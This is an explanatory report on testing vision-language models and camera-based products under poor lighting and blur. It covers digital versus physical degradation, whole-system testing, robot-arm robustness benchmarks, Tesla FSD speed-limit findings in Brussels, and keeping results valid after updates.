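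Some of these settings can be converted to physical units afterwards. The darkest setting in *DUALVISION* multiplies brightness by 0.1. If that applies to ordinary pixel values, it corresponds to 2.2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 7.3 stops less light, close to DarkQA's second-darkest level, where people often failed too. DarkQA's stops and Fauzan and Surya's metres of visibility are better scales because another team can try to reproduce them with a lamp or a fog machine.

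### A perfect ranking that misses half the failures

Correlation does not measure absolute accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from every model's real score, or halving every score, leaves the correlation unchanged. The fourth premise therefore needs separate evidence, even if the first holds perfectly.

Suppose four models read 100 labels, first from desk photographs that software has darkened, then from real photographs taken beside the bed. People can read all the labels in both sets.

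| | Failures, edited | Failures, real | Same label failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 15 | 30 | 8 |
| Model 4 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| **Total** | **50** | **100** | **26** |

The models rank in the same order on the edited pictures as beside real beds, and the correlation is exactly 1. Anyone using the edited pictures to find the best model will correctly choose Model 1. But a pharmacy that accepts at most 10% errors on those pictures would also approve Model 2, which misreads 20% of labels beside real beds.

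The edited pictures also reveal only 26 of the 100 real failures, and 24 of the 50 failures they produce never happen with the camera. Some of the overlap is luck, since two of Model 2's failures would coincide even if they fell on labels at random (10% of 20). A developer who studied Model 2's ten digital failures to learn what goes wrong at night would spend more than half the time on labels that don't fail with the camera.

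The tester could double the digital failure rates, but would know to do so only after taking real photographs. The correction factor might also be different for another phone, lamp or model.

Digital benchmarks can also underestimate physical performance. *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests multimodal models on several scenes at a time, found that synthetic images were generally harder for them than real ones. Its synthetic scenes include oddities such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. Ruan and colleagues' generated pictures of difficult poses overstated how often OpenCLIP fails on real objects.

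In an extreme case from spacecraft research, tests on synthetic images greatly overstated performance on real ones. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a program on synthetic images to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation. The program's margin of error was set to contain the true orientation 90% of the time on synthetic images. On real camera images it did so only 9% to 15% of the time under a harsh lamp and 21% to 38% in the other lighting set-up. More data and better image features reduced the average rotation error by about 36 degrees on synthetic images, but by only about 3 degrees under the harsh lamp. The program was deliberately simple and is not a VLM, so these figures don't carry over to VLMs, but they show that an improvement on synthetic images can almost disappear on real ones.

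### The missing comparison for VLMs

No published study appears to have tested VLMs on the same objects and questions in both measured physical conditions and digital copies matched to them, though several have part of what such a comparison needs.

Cui and colleagues have collected the physical half of this comparison for documents. Each of their 6,775 scans and photographs has a digital original with known contents, and they retook pictures that were too blurred to read. Anyone could create the digital half by editing the originals to imitate the five conditions. However, they would have to guess how strong to make the edits, because Cui and colleagues describe the lighting in words such as "low-light" and "shadow".

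*DocPTBench* (2025) contains digital documents, photographs of them, and copies of the photographs flattened by software. On English pages, Dolphin, a document-reading model, had an error score of 20.5 on the digital originals, 57.5 on the photographs and 27.3 on the flattened copies. The distorted shape of the photographed pages appears to have caused about four fifths of the increase in this model's error, and a digital test limited to blur and noise would have missed most of that increase.

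Photographs collected in the wild usually have no matching clean version. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies how much a VLM can recover when clean visual tokens replace damaged ones. The team could not run this experiment on its 543 real low-light photographs because no bright versions exist. *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) calls for authentic pairs of clean and degraded photographs, with records of the camera settings and atmospheric conditions.

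### A study that would settle the matter

A matched study for medicine labels could use 300 real boxes, some glossy and some matt, with print of various sizes. For each box, the system would have to state the strength of the medicine.

The tester photographs each box twice with a phone on a fixed mount, in 500 lux at the label. The tester then takes two more photographs in each of four bad conditions: 20 lux with auto exposure, 20 lux with the camera settings from the desk, a lamp reflection on the label, and a motorised mount that imitates hand shake. That makes ten photographs per box, or 3,000 in all, which would take 75 hours at a minute and a half each. The tester saves the raw files and records the light, distance and settings.

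**Edited copies.** For each bad condition, software makes two degraded copies of a desk photograph. The first uses only measurements made in advance. For example, going from 500 to 20 lux divides the light by 25, or about 4.6 stops, and photographs of a grey card show how much noise the phone adds. For the second, the tester adjusts brightness, noise and sharpness until they match the real photograph taken in that condition. If only the second copy predicts the models' answers on the real photograph, the method of corruption works but the first copy used the wrong amounts of it, which is a failure of the third premise. If neither copy predicts them, the digital corruption is not a valid substitute for the physical condition.

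People then try to read the strength from every photograph and copy. The main comparison uses the boxes they can read in both versions. The share of boxes they can read in only one version is a separate result.

At least 20 VLMs answer the question for every picture, and the tester makes three comparisons for each condition:

- **Ranking:** the rank correlation between the models' accuracy on photographs and on copies, with and without subtracting what their desk accuracy predicts. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.8 would still have a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92.
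- **Absolute error:** each model's failure rate on the copies minus its failure rate on the photographs. An average over models could hide large errors in opposite directions, so the report should give every difference.
- **Overlap of failed items:** the number of boxes that a model fails in both versions, divided by the number it fails in either. For Model 2 in the example this is 4/26, or about 15%.

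The repeated photographs set a realistic standard for the overlap. If the two real photographs of each box share 70% of their failures, an edited copy that shares 65% with a real photograph is an excellent substitute, and one that shares 15% is a poor one.

The tester should decide in advance how closely digital results must match physical ones, such as failure rates within three percentage points of each other for every model. Digital editing may well meet that standard in some conditions but not others. It will probably work best for dim light with fixed camera settings and worst for the reflection, because software can only estimate where a lamp would appear on a glossy box. The tester would also need to check a result for one phone on others.

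### Which test for which purpose

Until such a study exists, the choice of test depends on what the tester wants to find out.

| Purpose | Adequate test | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Measure damage from an app's own resizing or compression | Digital edits | The tester has to run the app's actual code |
| Narrow a long list of models, or catch a large drop after an update | Digital edits | Close results need a camera |
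| Separate two causes, such as darkness and noise | Digital edits | The result applies to the formulas used |
| Explore many angles, distances and lamp positions | Rendered scenes | Real objects have to confirm the failures |
| Estimate the failure rate of a named phone in a stated light | Studio test | The result applies to the objects and camera tested |
| Estimate the failure rate in daily use | Field test | The photographs have to represent the users and their conditions |

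## Testing the whole deployed system

A VLM's score is not a reliable measure of a product that uses it, because the product determines which pictures and instructions reach the model. For example, a tester could send a photograph of a medicine box straight to a VLM, then put on smart glasses that use the same VLM, look at the box and ask the same question. The two results may differ greatly.

### Between the scene and the answer

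| Step | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Automatic camera settings | A slow shutter blurs the "5 mg" |
| Downscaling | The letters end up with too few pixels |
| Video compression | Thin strokes disappear |
| Smaller or compressed model | It misreads print that the full model can read |
| Hidden instructions, which the developer adds to each question | The product answers briefly, or declines more often |
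| Several frames | A sharp frame makes up for a blurred one, or old text stays in use |
| Retaking the picture | The user gets a second chance |

Downscaling alone can greatly reduce accuracy. *GLIMPSE* (Ramachandran, Arun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well software recognised words in video for a wearable device. The software got 89% of words right at 12 megapixels, 56% at 5 and 20% at 3. A 3-megapixel frame has about half as many pixels in each direction as a 12-megapixel one, so letters 20 pixels high shrink to 10.

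The 20% depends on how large the text was in the frame, so it is not a general figure for 3-megapixel cameras. *VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026) put a tiny grey-scale camera in each of two earbuds. Together, the two pictures have about a twentieth of the pixels in a 3-megapixel frame, yet the earbuds scored 94.3% on text reading in a study with 16 people, presumably because the text was larger or closer.

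Wearable devices shrink their video mainly to save power. Ramachandran and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared three ways of answering 208 questions about text in 112 videos:

| What the device sends | Right answers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12-megapixel video, 30 frames a second | 74% | 1.00 |
| 3-megapixel video, 2 frames a second | 41% | 0.49 |
| The same small video, plus text that the device has read at 12 megapixels | 72% | 0.49 |

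Testing only on the large video would overestimate the low-power version's accuracy by 33 points. The frame rate and compression also differ between the first two rows, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. The two-point difference between the first and last rows is about four questions.

The third version also shows how using several frames can create a new kind of error. When a frame is blurred, this version skips text recognition and reuses the latest earlier reading, marked with the current time. This works well if the wearer is still looking at the same label. But if the wearer puts down a 5 mg box and picks up a 50 mg one, and every new frame is blurred, the model could receive "5 mg" as if the device had just read it. Pointing at the text forces a fresh reading, but not everyone will point. A tester can check for this fault by swapping boxes between two questions and keeping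 the second box moving.

The hidden instructions given to the model also affect how a deployed system behaves. Ramachandran and colleagues' system, for instance, instructs the model to read text word by word and warns it when a picture is blurred or badly lit. Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment showed that models can be very sensitive to such wording, so a developer could change how often a product declines to answer without changing the model or the camera.

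### Smaller models on the device

A phone or robot that runs its own VLM doesn't have to send pictures anywhere, but it usually needs a small model or a quantised one, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, quantised to 4 bits, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. When mild digital blur was added to 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly, each model got three wrong.

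This is weak evidence about bad photographs, since Erol tested only one level of one corruption, and also about quantisation. The unquantised Qwen model scored 97 on both the clean and the blurred pictures, while the quantised one fell from 100 to 97. Erol infers that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur. But the quantised model scored 100 on the clean pictures only because Erol had selected pictures that it got right, and the two versions did equally well on the blurred ones.

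Other differences between the two small models were much larger. Erol took 100 pictures from one dataset and asked the models whether it was true that an object was *not* shown, when it was. SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed every time, and the quantised Qwen model did so 14 times. But Qwen's internal confidence stayed at about 99.9% across 2,000 general questions, although it got only 55.6% of them right. An app designed to request another photograph when Qwen's confidence was low would therefore never request one.

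To find out how compression affects a product, a tester should run the same model with and without compression on the same difficult captures, and choose those captures without looking at either version's answers.

### Which labels should count?

R, as defined earlier, covers only captures that people can read. For a whole product, the tester has to decide which picture those people should see. Suppose someone uses an app on 100 medicine boxes beside the bed, and the app gives the right strength for 45 of them:

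| What people look at | Labels they can read | The app's score |
|---|---|---|
| A well-exposed reference photograph of each box | 80 | 45/80 = 56% |
| The photograph the app took | 70 | 45/70 = 64% |
| The shrunken file the model received | 50 | 45/50 = 90% |

The 90% is a fair score for the model, but the box owner's whole system fails on 35 labels that would be clear in a good photograph. The camera causes 10 of those failures, the shrinking causes 20 and the model causes only 5, so a better model would hardly help.

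Outside testers often can't save the image file at every step, as developers can, but they can photograph a chart of random letters in decreasing sizes and find the smallest line that the product reads. If the model alone reads much smaller letters from the original photograph, the product is probably losing detail before the image reaches the model.

Retakes complicate the score further. Suppose a product reads 60% of labels correctly from one photograph, misreads 10% and asks for another photograph of the remaining 30%. If each retake had the same chances and the user took up to three photographs in total, 83% of labels would end in a right answer, 14% in a wrong one and 3% in none. Retakes therefore produce many more right answers but also more wrong ones, because each is another chance to misread. In practice the chances vary between photographs. A second photograph in the same dark room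 may well fail again, while one taken after the advice to turn on a light may succeed. Only a test with people using the product can measure the effect of retakes.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

People who test biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition, face the same problem. An algorithm may match stored fingerprints very well and still fail at a border gate where travellers have wet hands. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, therefore distinguishes three kinds of evaluation, which carry over to VLM products with little change:

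| Evaluation | In biometrics | For a label-reading app |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Algorithms process a stored set of samples | Several VLMs answer questions about the same stored photographs |
| Scenario | Volunteers use a complete system in a simulated application | Volunteers use the app on known boxes in a room with set lighting |
| Operational | The system's actual users use it in its actual setting | Owners of the app use it on their own medicines at home |

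These levels describe how much of the system is tested, regardless of whether the photographs come from a studio or the field. Garg and colleagues' study used photographs from people's homes, but it was a technology evaluation because the models received stored files and nobody could retake a picture. The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues was close to an operational evaluation.

Each level provides information that the others can't. Only a technology evaluation gives every model exactly the same input. A scenario evaluation includes the camera, the processing and the retakes, and the tester still knows what is printed on each box. In an operational evaluation, the tester often doesn't know the right answer, and can't recreate the conditions afterwards, but only this level shows how the product performs when its owners use it.

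Kim and colleagues compared complete products by having 74 people rate answers from the team's earbuds and from Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 17 tasks. The average ratings were almost the same, 3.33 for the earbuds and 3.32 for the glasses, even though the earbuds have far weaker cameras. This is good evidence that camera quality alone doesn't determine how useful people find a product. The products still aren't interchangeable, because the earbuds' cameras don't record colour and would be a poor choice for someone who tells their tablets apart by colour.

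### When the answer is a movement

A robot can turn a misreading into a movement before anyone has a chance to check it. Most tests of this run in simulation, where a collision costs nothing. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. They changed seven things separately, including the position of the outside camera and the light. These are the success rates for some of the models:

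| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| **Average of all ten** | **90.6%** | **28.5%** | **61.0%** |

Some of the camera changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. The team moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Knocking a tripod might turn a camera by a few degrees but would hardly move it 75 degrees around the table, so the 28.5% is not an estimate of the effect of a small bump.

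The wrist camera helped a lot, probably because its view of the object stays much the same when the outside camera moves. Retraining helped even more. After training on more than 20,000 varied examples, one version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.8% of the tasks with a moved camera, up from 55.6%. But the training examples came from the same software as the test, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of change that the software doesn't produce.

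A robot can also fail a task for reasons other than misreading the scene. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models' success rate fell almost to zero, and the models often carried out the original task. They seem to have learned, in part, which movement goes with which scene. Testers should therefore record whether the robot went to the wrong object, missed the right one or stopped, since each points to a different cause.

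Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used the same family of simulated tasks but searched for the most harmful light and object rotation. They did not vary the camera's position. Here are their results as success rates:

| Model | Nothing changed | Random light | Worst light found | Random rotation | Worst rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62% | 37% | 44% | 17% |
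| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74% | 52% | 58% | 32% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% | 50.5% | 12% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 95% | 88% | 65% | 14% |

Even the worst lighting hardly affected π0.5, so sensitivity to light doesn't seem to be inherent in this type of model. Rotation remained a serious problem for all four models. But the search allowed any orientation, including a cup lying on its side, and some of these poses may make the task impossible for any controller. A tester can check this by having a person attempt the task, steering the arm by remote control.

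*Eva-VLA* also caused failures on a real robot arm in three tasks of the form "put A into B". The arm often moved jerkily or swung back and forth, which could injure someone nearby even if the arm eventually completed the task.

Smaller camera changes can be fairly harmless. Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, had a simulated wheeled robot drive to a named object in a room that it had not seen in training. They raised or lowered its camera by 20 cm and varied the light, with three different visual encoders:

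| Visual encoder | Usual height and light | Camera 20 cm lower | Camera 20 cm higher | Very low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.5% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 77.1% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 80.5% | 79.7% | 82.2% | 70.9% |

Each figure comes from about 360 attempts at 12 objects, which gives a margin of error of at least 4 points. Given that margin, camera height made no clear difference with SigLIP2, although very low light probably did. The team had cropped, distorted and recoloured many of the training pictures, which may explain some of this stability.

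Most of the failures were collisions rather than harmless stops. With SigLIP2 under normal conditions, the robot reached its goal in 80.5% of attempts, collided with something in 15.5% and ran out of time in 4%. Robot tests should therefore report the collision rate alongside the success rate, just as tests of a label reader should report wrong doses alongside refusals.

Subedi and colleagues then ran the system on a real robot, which succeeded in 70.7% of 82 trials. An existing navigation model succeeded in 60.9%, but with so few trials, chance could explain the gap. The trials varied the starting position, objects and background but not the camera height, so the camera results still apply only to the simulation.

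### Speed signs in Brussels

In November 2026, Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, and other journalists reported that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) had misidentified road signs. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. The reports trace back to a September study published by Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, which summarises it in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026).

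The group drove about 400 km over three days in July, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). In the Brussels region, FSD broke the limit on 55% of the tested stretches with a 30 km/h limit, and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. It also exceeded 20 km/h in five of 12 residential zones. The group also found that FSD showed the right limit in none of six cycle streets, where cars may not overtake bicycles, and repeatedly tried to overtake them (Landymore, 2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*). The result for 30 km/h zones is hard to dismiss, but the samples of residential zones and cycle streets are small.

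The car's screen often showed the 30 km/h sign correctly. A few seconds later, with no new sign in between, the car gave the limit as 50 km/h and sped up, as Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* describes. Most of these errors are therefore not quite misreadings. In the terms used for the medicine label, they are false judgements rather than substitutions, like reading an expiry date correctly and then calling the expired medicine in date. A test that showed the system pictures of signs and asked what they said would have missed them.

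EU rules for speed assistance, published on EUR-Lex (2023), distinguish the "applicable" limit, which is the legal maximum for that vehicle on that road, from the "perceived" limit, which the car's system determines. A whole-system test should record both, along with the sign in view and the car's actual speed, so that the tester can see where an error arises.

Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, so it had an interest in finding faults, but the design of its test answers some obvious objections. The testers used the standard driving mode and had turned off the setting that lets the car exceed the limit. An ordinary sign reader in a Citroën C3 got every sign right on the same stretches, so a camera could read the signs. Autoblog.nl reports that FSD broke the limit even more often, 59% of the time, on stretches with no car ahead and no red light, which counts against Tesla's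 argument that FSD matches the speed of surrounding traffic. Johanna.be also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

The coverage doesn't establish whether FSD contains a VLM, so the study is evidence about how to test a complete camera-based system, but not direct evidence about VLMs. It also concerned traffic rules rather than poor visibility.

Official attention to visibility has come mainly from the United States, where the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after FSD crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's published safety figures can't show how safe FSD is in such conditions because, as Tesla acknowledges on its *Article 39* page, its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, time of day or lighting. Suppose that FSD and human drivers both crash once per million kilometres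 by day and three times per million at night. If FSD does 90% of its driving by day and humans do 70%, FSD will average 1.2 crashes per million kilometres and humans 1.6, so FSD will look 25% safer even though it is no safer than humans by day or at night.

The Netherlands approved FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, in April 2026, and Belgium and several other European countries followed. *Q&A* (2026), by the European road-safety organisation ETSC, reports that EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December.

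### Keeping results valid after an update

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time. If so, results from July may not apply to the car that member states vote on in December. Apps and smart glasses have the same problem, often in a worse form, because a developer can replace the model on its servers without any visible update on the phone.

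Testers should record the date and time of each test, the device, the versions of its operating system, camera software and app, and the model's name if the developer gives it. To detect a change that the developer hasn't announced, they have to repeat the same test, because these records won't show it.

A practical way to test an update is to run the system before and after it on a fixed set of physical scenes, such as 100 medicine boxes with marked positions for the phone, box and lamp. Suppose the system reads 90 boxes correctly before the update and 83 after it, with eight answers turning wrong and one turning right. McNemar's test gives (8 − 1)² / 9 ≈ 5.4, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. Before attributing the drop to the update, the tester should also measure how many answers change between two runs of the same version.

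If the app accepts stored pictures, replaying the old photographs helps locate the cause. If the new version misreads photographs that the old version read correctly, the developer has probably changed the model, its instructions or how the app processes the file. If it still reads the old photographs but fails on new ones, the camera software or the studio may have changed. Lamps dim and print fades, so the tester should measure the light each time and photograph the boxes with a second camera whose settings never change.

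The boxes should stay private. Published pictures of them can end up in training data, which may raise the system's score without improving its performance on other boxes. The boxes are hard to keep secret when the product is online, because every test sends the pictures to its developer. The tester can therefore replace some of the boxes in each round with new ones of similar difficulty. If the system improves only on the old boxes, it has probably learned those boxes. Fictional pharmacy stickers make replacements cheap. The tester can publish the full method and a few examples so that others can build their own set.

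Even a good fixed set covers only the problems that someone thought of. An incident log can reveal others. For each reported error, it should include:

- the picture and the question, if the user agrees to share them
- the full answer and the right one
- the versions and, as far as possible, the light and distance
- whether people can read the picture
- what the user did next, and any harm

The log should also include near misses. In the Belgian tests, the supervising driver sometimes had to abort an attempt to overtake a cyclist. Nobody was hurt, but testers can learn as much about the system from each aborted attempt as they would have from a collision.

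The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how often a product fails. Reports can double because twice as many people use the product, and users report only the errors they notice. Someone who can't see the label may never learn that the dose was wrong. An incident log is more useful as a source of new tests. If a user reports that the glasses gave the strength of the previous medicine box, the tester can recreate the situation with two boxes and a moving hand, repeat it with other pairs of boxes, and add it to the fixed test set for the next update.
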